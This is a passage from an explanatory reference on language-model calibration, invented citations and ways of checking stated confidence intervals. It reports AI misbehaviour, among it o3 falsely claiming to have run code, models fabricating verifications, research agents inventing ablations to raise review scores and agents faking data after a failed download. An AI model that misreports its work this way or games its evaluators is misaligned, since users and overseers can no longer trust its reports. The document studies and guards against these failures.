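The table gives less support to Leng and colleagues' further claim that ordinary PPO, without confidence requests, worsens calibration. For Llama3-8B, calibration error on direct answers fell after PPO on four of six tests, and in nine of twelve comparisons when answers with step-by-step reasoning are included. For Mistral-7B, the error on direct answers rose on five of six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time. A likely reason is that ordinary prompts elicit few confidence scores, so the bias rarely affects the reward, while PPO often makes answers more accurate. A reward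 for narrow intervals should likewise affect a model only if it writes intervals during training.

### A better-calibrated constant

The repaired models had lower calibration error, but their stated confidence did not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. With PPO-M, Mistral-7B got 88.8% of the science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to random. On school mathematics it got 10.2% right, with an ECE of 0.796. Both results are consistent with a model that states a confidence of about 0.9 on every question, which is close to its accuracy in science but far above its accuracy in mathematics. Leng and colleagues' analysis of token probabilities also supports this interpretation. On TruthfulQA, the PPO model favoured the number 10 and the PPO-M model favoured 9.

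PPO-M gave Llama3-8B a higher AUROC than PPO with confidence requests did on five of the six tests of direct answers, but it gave Mistral-7B a lower one on five of six.

The repairs themselves may be part of the reason. Both treat an answer as deserving confidence if raters prefer it or the reward model scores it highly, without using the correct answers. A fluent falsehood with a high score would therefore still earn more reward when the model states it confidently. PPO-C also gives the model no reason to state an intermediate value, even when that is its honest confidence. Its bonus is proportional to the stated confidence, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 10 whenever it can expect an above-average score and 0 whenever it can't. The interval score, by contrast, gives the model the best expected score for stating honest bounds.

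Leng and colleagues found that DPO worked better with the confidence terms of PPO-M added than without them, when both versions used the same extra data. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, adding the terms raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72. On science questions answered directly, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.72, but the calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.01 to 0.10.

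### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Leng and colleagues compared high numbers with low ones, but they did not compare an answer that states a confidence with the same answer without one. A model trained on a reward that favours high numbers could therefore learn to replace "3" with "9" without learning to state a confidence unprompted. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) included answers with no stated confidence in *Relying on the Unreliable*, but they studied phrases instead of numbers.

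In one test, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the opening words of answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" The openings, such as "I think it's", named no capital, so the scores reflect the phrasing and not the accuracy of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a typical emphatic opening would beat a typical hedged one about 94% of the time, and a plain opening would beat either even more often.

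The pattern is much weaker in the human data. Zhou and colleagues searched the four datasets behind this reward model for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. But raters did not favour emphasis. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%).

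These results are correlations, and hedged answers may lose partly because they are worse, since people and models tend to hedge when they know less. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of emphatic ones. A rater who disliked hedged answers only for their errors would produce the same pattern. Errors can't directly explain the reward model's scores, because the responses it scored contained no answers. But it could have learned from such ratings to score hedged answers lower, and then applied that to the phrase alone.

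Models at different stages of training behave as they would if preference training penalised hedging. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse. The Llama 2 base models and their preference-trained counterparts differed in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people act on such phrases. They showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and almost as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain "23%" may therefore convey as much certainty as "I'm certain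 it's 23%", and this evidence suggests that it receives a higher reward.

People can learn to take hedges into account when they find out which answers were right. In another version of the task, participants got feedback after every question, and the system's phrasing matched its accuracy. After about 20 rounds, they relied on emphatic answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. Raters in preference training usually get no such feedback.

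These results are hard to apply to intervals, because an interval partly resembles each kind of phrase. "About 23%, perhaps anywhere from 5% to 40%" is a numerical hedge, and if raters react to it as they do to "I'm not sure", training should favour a bare "23%". But "23% (95% CI 14–31%)" looks like a research finding, and a reader may take the bounds as a sign that someone measured the effect. The evidence on hedging therefore gives no reason to expect a general reward for intervals. If there is one, it more likely comes from their resemblance to research findings, a possibility that the experiments on citations help to assess.

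### Asking for sources and getting invented ones

Naboulsi measured how often models invent citations, using the 900 questions described earlier. The questions cover US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, and the rest concern obscure or non-existent ones. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. The first analysis covered twelve versions, or checkpoints, of three open models: each base model and its versions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at final release. A second analysis added three checkpoints.

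Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. One contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations. A third included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The last did not mention sources but included a request for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, because a longer answer has more room for citations, real or invented.

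When Naboulsi asked for citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in checkpoints trained beyond the base model. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%. The longer answers reached only about 45%, so most of the rise came from the request for sources rather than extra length. With all fifteen checkpoints, the rise was almost the same, from 35% to 75%.

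The size of the effect depends on how strictly Naboulsi checked the citations, but both versions of the check support the same conclusion. The figures above correct for some fabricated citations that an automatic search of bibliographic and legal databases had accepted as real. Under the originally registered procedure, the rise was from 32% to 57%, and asking for citations led to 13 points more fabrication than asking for length, instead of 28.

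The fall in the base models is weak evidence about honesty, because base models often fail to follow instructions. The base version of OLMo 2 included a citation in 5% of its answers across the four prompts, compared with 76% for the final version. Qwen2.5-72B, the one base model in the added group, behaved like the further-trained models. Its rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for sources.

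Much of the effect also comes from the number of citations, since a model that gives two has two chances to invent one. When Naboulsi adjusted for this number in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the difference between base and further-trained models in how they responded to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.8 to 2.3. Citing more therefore does not explain the whole increase.

### Why the citation study does not settle the cause

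Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards fabrication, each further stage should increase it most for real but obscure sources, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest. Fabrication for such sources rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply for well-known sources. The odds ratio for the extra rise per stage was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). In the larger analysis it was 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction. The study therefore lacks what would have been its clearest evidence against a general explanation, such as that more training makes models more likely to supply whatever a question asks for.

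The timing of the rise is a further problem for the reward explanation. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final versions. Most of the increase therefore came before preference training, during a stage in which models imitate example answers and no rater or reward model scores their own attempts. Models might have picked up the habit from those examples if they were full of references, but that would fit the rival explanation discussed earlier, that models imitate human text.

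Preference training may still have increased citation. In all three model families, the number of citations per answer rose by at least half between supervised fine-tuning and the next stage. In the smaller Tülu 3 model, for example, it rose from 0.9 to 1.4. A reward for sourced answers would have this effect, but so would better instruction-following, because instructions strongly affect how often models cite. When the prompt welcomed uncertainty, 32% of answers contained any citation, compared with 68% when the prompt only asked the question.

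Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results. A language model with web access judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels used to check it. On a sample of 150 citations chosen to include many fabrications, the model's weighted accuracy was 72%, and it mistook real citations for fabricated ones more often than the reverse. Its judgments also became harsher partway through the work and stayed that way, although tests found no clear sign that this favoured one prompt over another. All fifteen checkpoints are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

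The closest earlier result, according to Naboulsi, comes from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead their evaluators even when nobody trains them to do so. This makes the reward explanation more plausible, but it does not show that raters reward invented sources.

### Do judges reward citations?

Fabricating citations benefits a model only if raters or reward models favour answers that contain them. Naboulsi built a simple artificial judge that uses only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and venues look plausible. It has no information about whether the sources exist. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu 3 models and tested it on pairs of answers from OLMo 2, where it chose the final version over the base model 86% of the time.

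Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number, 856 were ties, and the final version won 38 of the other 48. Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewards quantity, and does not claim that it favoured references because they looked convincing. The judge was built for the study and is not a reward model that a developer has used, so tests with it can show what an unchecked reward would favour but not what real raters favour.

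*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied the choices of real raters. Its larger dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question. Both answers drew on the same retrieved documents, and each contained at least one citation. The paper used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer changed its chance of being chosen, with other features, including length and content, held fixed.

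An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations made the researchers 3.5 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. The same increase in diversity, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources, made them 1.8 points more likely to prefer it. Both effects are small. Since the first estimate holds diversity fixed, it partly describes answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly. Adding a new source changes both features at once, so the two figures do not show whether one more genuine reference helps or hurts.

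Every answer in this study had a citation, so it leaves out the most relevant comparison, between answers with citations and answers without. Its result therefore does not clearly contradict the idea that raters reward the look of research. Much of the artificial judge's preference came from pairs in which the base model cited nothing and the final version cited something. A rater could find the tenth reference tiresome and still prefer one reference to none. The researchers could also open the cited sources, which makes them more demanding than an ordinary rater who reads a statistic without checking it.

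Hou and colleagues then had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. The effect of citation quantity varied by model. With Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, more citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 12.8 points, nearly four times the human effect. The drop was 2.1 points with Llama, and the estimates for Gemma and Qwen were not statistically significant. If developers use such models in place of human raters, the incentive to cite will depend on which model they choose. The stronger preference for variety could also reward invented citations, since a model that cannot open the sources cannot tell whether they are real.

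The human effects were in the same directions in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons. People were also less likely to choose an answer whose numbered citations did not match its reference list. Raters can see that kind of error without looking anything up, just as they can see when an interval leaves out its own estimate.

### Testing the interval itself

Leng and colleagues' method could test invented intervals with little change. An experimenter could write a question about a trial that never took place and have a reward model score four versions of an answer: one saying that there is no figure, one giving "23%", one giving "23% (95% CI 14–31%)", and one widening the bounds to 4–38%. Every number would be false, so accuracy could not explain a difference in score among the last three.

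The difference in reward between the admission and the interval would estimate the net reward for inventing an interval, which is b when the reward model does no checking. The difference between the bare figure and the interval would show whether adding bounds raises the reward, and the difference between the two intervals would show whether narrow bounds score higher than wide ones. Human raters could judge the same versions, with and without time to search for the trial. To find out whether the reward causes the habit, the experimenter would then have to train one model with the original reward model and another with a corrected one, as in PPO-M, and count the intervals each invents when nobody has asked for one.

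## Intervals presented as research findings or calculations: how to check them

Most people who read "23% (95% CI 14–31%)" in an answer can't run experiments on the model, but they can check whether the study or calculation behind the numbers exists. Calibration doesn't matter for this check, because a model can copy an interval correctly from a trial without estimating its own uncertainty, and an invented interval is a false report even if it happens to contain the true effect.

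A full check has four steps: find the source, find the figure in it, repeat the calculation, and test whether the numbers agree with one another. A reader may reasonably start with the last step, because it is the quickest and numbers that disagree usually indicate a mistake. If the numbers agree, the other three steps are still necessary.

Most of the error rates below come from studies of references and single numbers, not intervals. They suggest where a reported interval can go wrong, but they don't measure how often intervals are wrong.

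### Finding the source

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. They found an error in 55% of the references, and 28% matched no publication. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines. About 7% were fabricated and 49% were correct in every detail. The first fabrication rate is about four times the second, but the studies used different models, questions and specialties, so neither is a general rate for medical answers.

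ChatGPT-5's most common mistake was a wrong PubMed identifier, the number that leads to a paper in the main medical database. It got 37% of these wrong, far more than the share of papers it invented, so a paper with a wrong identifier may still exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of published papers, which found invented titles and authors attached to identifiers of unrelated papers. Even when an identifier works, then, a reader has to open the record and compare its title and authors with the ones in the answer.

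If the answer names no study, searching a database for the treatment and the outcome is safer than asking the model for a citation. Naboulsi found that requests for citations also produced more invented ones.

Asking a second model whether the claim looks right is a poor substitute for finding the source. *MedFabric* (2026) tests whether models can spot fabricated words in medical answers. GPT-4o's F1 score, which reflects both missed fabrications and false alarms, was 91.3 out of 100 when it was given the correct evidence and 60.2 when it was given only the answer. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards and the test isn't specific to numbers, but a better model would have the same difficulty with a plausible interval from an obscure trial.

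### Finding the figure in the source

A reader who opens the paper can tell whether the model got a real interval wrong, for example by writing 14–31% when the trial reported 14–37%, or invented an interval the trial never reported. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an automated system for meta-analysis, makes the same distinction when it checks the statistics it has extracted from papers. It counts a wrong value as "corrected" if the right one is in the text, and as "hallucinated" only if the core numbers are missing entirely. It also rejects numbers from passages about other studies, which are easy to mistake for the paper's own results.

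Models make more mistakes with results than with simple descriptions of a trial. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, models filled in tables from 36 studies. ChatGPT-4o completed 82% of the cells for background characteristics without error, but only 64% of those for outcomes. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports 95% accuracy for Claude 2, an early model, on 58 items from each of ten trials, but accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% across categories of item.

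When a model has the paper, it seems to invent information much less often than it makes errors. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models were about 80% accurate and had a hallucination rate of about 2.5%. If both figures describe the same kind of extraction, roughly one error in eight is an invention. Using two models cut the hallucination rate to 0.25%, and accuracy reached 94% where they agreed. These results also come from older models, and newer ones may do better.

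A number can appear in the source and still be wrong in the answer. For *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 research papers written by AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools. They compared each number with the files the agents had produced. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right result, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing from the files.

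Some of these misattributions were small, such as a result from one run reported as the average of several. Others confused unrelated quantities. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations in a quantum circuit by 1.57, but the matching number in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers may not have been invented either, because an agent could have computed a value without saving it. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed, so the 53 unsupported ones don't give an overall error rate. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place.

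Searching the source for the number misses this kind of error. In these files, a search would have found a match for 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made numbers wrong by changing the last digits, 88% of the altered values still matched something. Chance matches should be less common in a medical paper, which contains far fewer numbers, but they can still occur because a trial may report several outcomes, time points and subgroups.

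*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps each number in an automated meta-analysis tied to its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions. A reader can check these details by hand. An interval of 14–31% might appear in the trial report but describe hospital admissions instead of deaths, or deaths after 30 days instead of a year.

A language model can help with this step, but its judgment shouldn't be final. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and excerpts as the annotators, and it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Their checker, which compares the words around a number with the labels in the files, accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. But annotators traced an estimated 57% of the numbers it left unconfirmed in the held-out sample. Failing to find a figure is therefore a reason to keep looking,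 and not yet evidence that the model made it up.

### Analyses that never took place

An answer may present its interval as the result of the model's own calculation instead of a published study's finding. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that outputs from a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often included claims to have run Python code, though the model had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, its replies sometimes defended them with more false details, such as that it had run the code on its own laptop. The cases came from tests that looked for this behaviour, so they don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

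According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the released models can use Python to analyse data. "I calculated this in Python" could therefore be true, but only in a conversation where the tool is available.

Later models have improved but still make such claims. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of test prompts that called for an unavailable tool, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out both a tool call and its result, as if a program had run. Text that looks like program output isn't evidence of a calculation when the model could have typed it, so the reader needs the record kept by the software that runs the tools.

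*Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a later system card, lists one case where the model fabricated a verification and another where it claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't. Neither case involves a statistic, but "I checked the interval" is the same type of claim.

Technical detail doesn't make a claimed analysis more credible. *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software* asked four free chatbots which statistical software five articles had used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that had used none. All four chatbots named software for one review and two did so for the other, some with version numbers such as "SPSS 29.0". The pilot was small, but it shows how easily a model can add a detail that readers associate with careful work.

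Studies of research agents give error rates because agents leave code and logs that others can inspect. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models tested, and its own submissions passed most often. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who took their papers from this benchmark, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six, but like the original judge it placed OpenAI's agents first.

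A paper can fail the check even if the agent didn't invent its results. Typical failures include reporting ten repetitions when the agent ran nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 100 research tasks each and counted invented results separately from the broader category of unsupported claims. An AI judge inspected the code, logs and data files as well as the reports, and it agreed with human experts on 92% of individual labels in the 50 runs they also examined. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in three runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-max. But 60.5% of all runs contained a claim that no experiment in the run supported, and such claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Better models may therefore invent fewer intervals but still attach real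 ones to the wrong analysis.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, which test a method with parts of it removed, the writing agent often made some up, and the paper's review score rose. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data stopped this only if the agent also had enough real results to report.

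### Repeating the calculation

If the source gives the underlying data, the reader can recompute the interval. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reprints an example from one of Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence. Two trials compared an oral cholera vaccine with a placebo. Their log risk ratios were −1.43 (standard error 0.11) and −0.60 (standard error 0.15). The review's pooled risk ratio was 0.36, with a 95% interval of 0.16–0.81.

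The review used a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, and estimated the variance between trials at 0.33. Adding this to each trial's own variance gives 0.33 + 0.11² ≈ 0.342 and 0.33 + 0.15² ≈ 0.353. Each trial's weight is one divided by its total variance, so the two count almost equally. Their weighted average is about −1.02, which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.36. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, or about 0.42. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average and converting back reproduces the published interval to within rounding.

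A reader who can't recompute an interval can ask a model to run the code, as long as the inputs come from the paper and the tool's own record shows the output. But many answers give only the final result, and then the reader can check only whether the printed numbers are consistent with each other.

### Testing the arithmetic

Suppose a model writes "risk ratio 0.77 (95% CI 0.69–0.86), p = 0.03". The usual interval for a risk ratio is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be the square root of the product of the bounds:

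√(0.69 × 0.86) ≈ 0.77.

The estimate and the interval agree. The distance between the bounds is 2 × 1.96 standard errors, so

standard error = (ln 0.86 − ln 0.69) / 3.92 ≈ 0.0562.

Dividing the logarithm of the estimate by this gives

z = ln 0.77 / 0.0562 ≈ −4.65,

which means that the result is 4.65 standard errors away from no effect. The corresponding two-sided p-value is about 0.000003, ten thousand times smaller than the one in the sentence. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if every printed number were rounded in the direction that most favours the model, the p-value would be only about 0.00002.

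The p-value therefore can't belong to that interval, but the arithmetic doesn't show which of them is wrong. An estimate of 0.77 with p = 0.03 would have an interval of about 0.61–0.98, so the model may have given the right p-value with the wrong bounds. Both may also be real results of different tests, for example if the p-value comes from a comparison between subgroups and the model misattributed it.

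Replacing 0.03 with 0.000003 makes the line consistent, but it doesn't show that any trial exists. The bounds come from the hypothetical trial at the start of this reference, yet the corrected line would pass every arithmetic test. The real cholera result also passes, with the same steps giving a z of about 2.47 and a p-value of 0.01.

A failed test also doesn't show that a model invented the line, because people make these mistakes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. When its developers ran it on about 250,000 p-values in psychology, around half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. A similar check, GRIM, tests whether an average is possible for the sample size. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47.

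The symmetry test also has exceptions, because some valid methods, including many based on resampling the data, give intervals that are lopsided on the logarithmic scale. A lopsided interval is a reason to look up how the researchers calculated it.

### When the model runs the code

An interval produced by running code on real data is a statistical estimate, even if a language model wrote the code. Its validity depends on the data and the method, so a model whose stated confidence is very unreliable could still calculate a good interval.

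A model could also calculate a misleading interval with code that has no errors. For example, it might pool the two cholera trials with a fixed-effect method, which assumes that the vaccine has the same true effect in both. This gives a risk ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.27–0.38, much narrower than the published 0.16–0.81. But one trial found a risk ratio of 0.24 and the other 0.55, a difference far too large to be due to chance, so the assumption is almost certainly false. A reader told only that the interval was "calculated in Python" would not know this.

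The data may be false as well. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents for analysing Earth science data that, when a download failed, generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate model output. A standard formula applied to those numbers would give a correctly computed interval that did not describe any real data. The developers now use an automatic check that stops the program when it finds this pattern. They also found invented tables that cited real datasets, and an answer that placed an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the coast. The distance was roughly right, but it came from the model's general knowledge and looked the same as the figures calculated from data.

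To check a computed interval, a reader therefore needs the original data, the code that ran and the tool's recorded output. The agent's working notes are also worth reading, because in 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

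## How often stated intervals contain the true value

When a model offers an interval as its own judgement, there is no source to look up or code to rerun. Researchers instead collect the model's intervals on hundreds of questions with known answers and measure their coverage, the share that contain the true value. They need many questions because one result, such as whether GPT-5.1's range for Montreal's population in 2027 turns out to be right, is weak evidence of how reliable the model's intervals are.

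### Forecasts of numbers in the news

For their QuantSightBench test, Qin and Andriushchenko used news articles to create 1,000 questions about figures due between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was about the year's shortfall in silver supply, which came to 117.6 million ounces. They chose models whose knowledge ended before September 2025 and, in the main test, let the models search about 320,000 news articles.

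Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 79.1% of its 90% intervals containing the true value. xAI's Grok 4 followed at 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance could plausibly shift each figure by about 2.5 points in either direction, so Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 are effectively level. Chance can't explain why even the best model fell 11 points short of 90%.

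These results may even slightly overstate how often the intervals contain the true value in forecasts, because not every question is a forecast. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model could remember the answer or find it in the articles.

Coverage depended heavily on the size of the true value. When it was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that models have a weak grasp of scale. Rounding may also contribute, since a range of "2 to 4" allows an error of a third in either direction, while the range for Montreal allows only about 5%.

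Qin and Andriushchenko also tested models without the tool for searching news articles, giving them either the question alone or the question with a short background text. The background text generally improved coverage, and the search tool generally improved it further, most clearly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But two commercial models did slightly worse with search than with the background text. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true answer 76–78% of the time with the background text, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 74.6% with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70–73% to 68.0%. Coverage was about 86% when a model needed one round of searching and 65% when it needed five, probably because models search longer on harder questions.

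More reasoning raised coverage for three of the four models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at different reasoning effort settings. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, going from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only two percentage points. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort and slightly lower at its highest setting than at its lowest.

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models widened their ranges at each step, but not by enough, and the gap between the nominal level and the actual coverage grew. Coverage was lower when the prompt didn't state a level. GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% of the answers without a stated level and 75.3% when the prompt named 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 67.0% to 73.6%. The lower figures aren't errors in themselves, because an interval without a level has no nominal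 coverage to compare them with. But they suggest that about one in three of the ranges a model volunteers on questions of this kind, like the one for Montreal, would miss the true value.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful interval. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value slightly less often than GPT-5.4's, but they had a clearly better interval score because they were more concentrated around plausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but still often missed the true value.

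The link between width and error mentioned earlier is the benchmark's main evidence that the intervals depend on the question. But Qin and Andriushchenko divided both width and error by the true value, and that division alone can create a link, so it may account for some of the one they reported. Suppose a model answers "80 to 120" to two questions whose true values are 100 and 25. The relative widths are 0.4 and 1.6, and the relative errors are 0 and 3. The answer with the larger error seems to have an interval four times as wide, even though the model gave the same interval both times.

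### When the requested level makes no difference

In an earlier test on small models, the requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often the intervals contained the answer. In 2025, Epstein and colleagues put 500 Fermi questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, and asked for intervals at levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

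The models had to give both bounds as whole powers of ten. Bounds this coarse should make a well-calibrated model's intervals contain the true value slightly more often than the stated confidence level, so the answer format doesn't explain this shortfall.

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a full distribution of possible answers, but that each response is based on only a random slice of it, as if that slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval calculated from it contains 58.5% of the full distribution (0.90 × 65%), and a 99% interval contains 64.4%. So if the full distribution is well calibrated, asking for 99% instead of 90% should raise coverage by only about six percentage points.

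This hypothesis fits the nearly flat results, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it independently. A model that ignored the requested level and always wrote the same interval would also produce a flat curve. The hypothesis does predict that the bounds will vary when the model answers the same question repeatedly, because each response uses a different slice. If the model is asked for 90% intervals, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds should recover the full distribution's 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues prove this mathematically but do not test it on a model.

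Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the true value much more often than the intervals it wrote. They did so 85% of the time at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. The comparison may favour the token probabilities, because the method can include a temperature setting tuned on questions with known answers, and it is unclear whether these figures used one. The interval score was better than for the written intervals at the 95% and 99% levels, but at 90% it worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. Epstein and colleagues could test only GPT-4o-mini this way, because the other two models' interfaces did not return enough probabilities.

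### Correcting the width afterwards

A statistician can repair poor coverage without changing the model, given enough questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction. For 99% intervals, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model for intervals on 500 calibration questions, separate from the test questions.
2. Score each interval by how far the truth lies outside it, s = max(L − y, y − U), where L and U are the bounds and y is the true value, all as powers of ten. A miss by two powers of ten scores 2, and a truth inside the interval scores zero or less.
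3. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.99 × 501, rounded up, which is the 496th. Only four intervals have a score ranked above it.
4. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that score.

For example, if the 496th score were 6, an interval of 10³ to 10⁵ would become 10⁻³ to 10¹¹. As long as the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the corrected intervals will contain the true value at least 99% of the time on average, however bad the original intervals were. In the experiment, coverage was close to the nominal level for all three models. At 99%, the average interval score fell by 59% across the three models. The figure in the paper's abstract is 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone.

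A correction may not work on questions unlike those it was fitted to. One fitted to QuantSightBench answers between 1 and 10, where most models came fairly close to 90% coverage, would probably be far too small for answers above 100,000. The correction also adds the same amount to every interval, so the added width doesn't reflect how uncertain a particular answer is.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, used a version that stretches each interval in proportion to its original width. They divided the error of each calibration estimate by the width of its interval, took a high value q from these ratios, and set the new bounds q widths above and below the estimate. With q = 2, an estimate of 30% with an interval of 29–31% gets a new interval of 26–34%, and one with an interval of 25–35% gets 10–50%. The model's narrower intervals stay narrower than its wider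 ones, which helps only if its narrower intervals tend to accompany smaller errors.

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the true values from raw data so that models could not just repeat a published figure. The original intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2, and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike in QuantSightBench, more reasoning did not significantly change coverage overall, although it made the intervals relatively wider.

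The correction brought coverage close to 95% for most groups of questions, but it was imprecise. Each group had at most 30 calibration questions. With 30 scores, the method has to use the largest to reach the 95% level, so one bad miss can set the width for the whole group.

GPT-5.2's intervals contained the true value only 20% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on news questions, even though the nominal confidence level was lower there. One reason is that the models knew little about some of the statistics. On questions from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%.

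The wording may also have contributed. The question about Germany asks for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey normally reflects only sampling error. In a survey of 500 people with a true share of 20%, that error is about 3.5 points in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, or 4.6 points here. A model that gave the interval a survey would report could therefore miss more than half the time, because that interval leaves out the model's uncertainty about the survey's result.

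### Newer models

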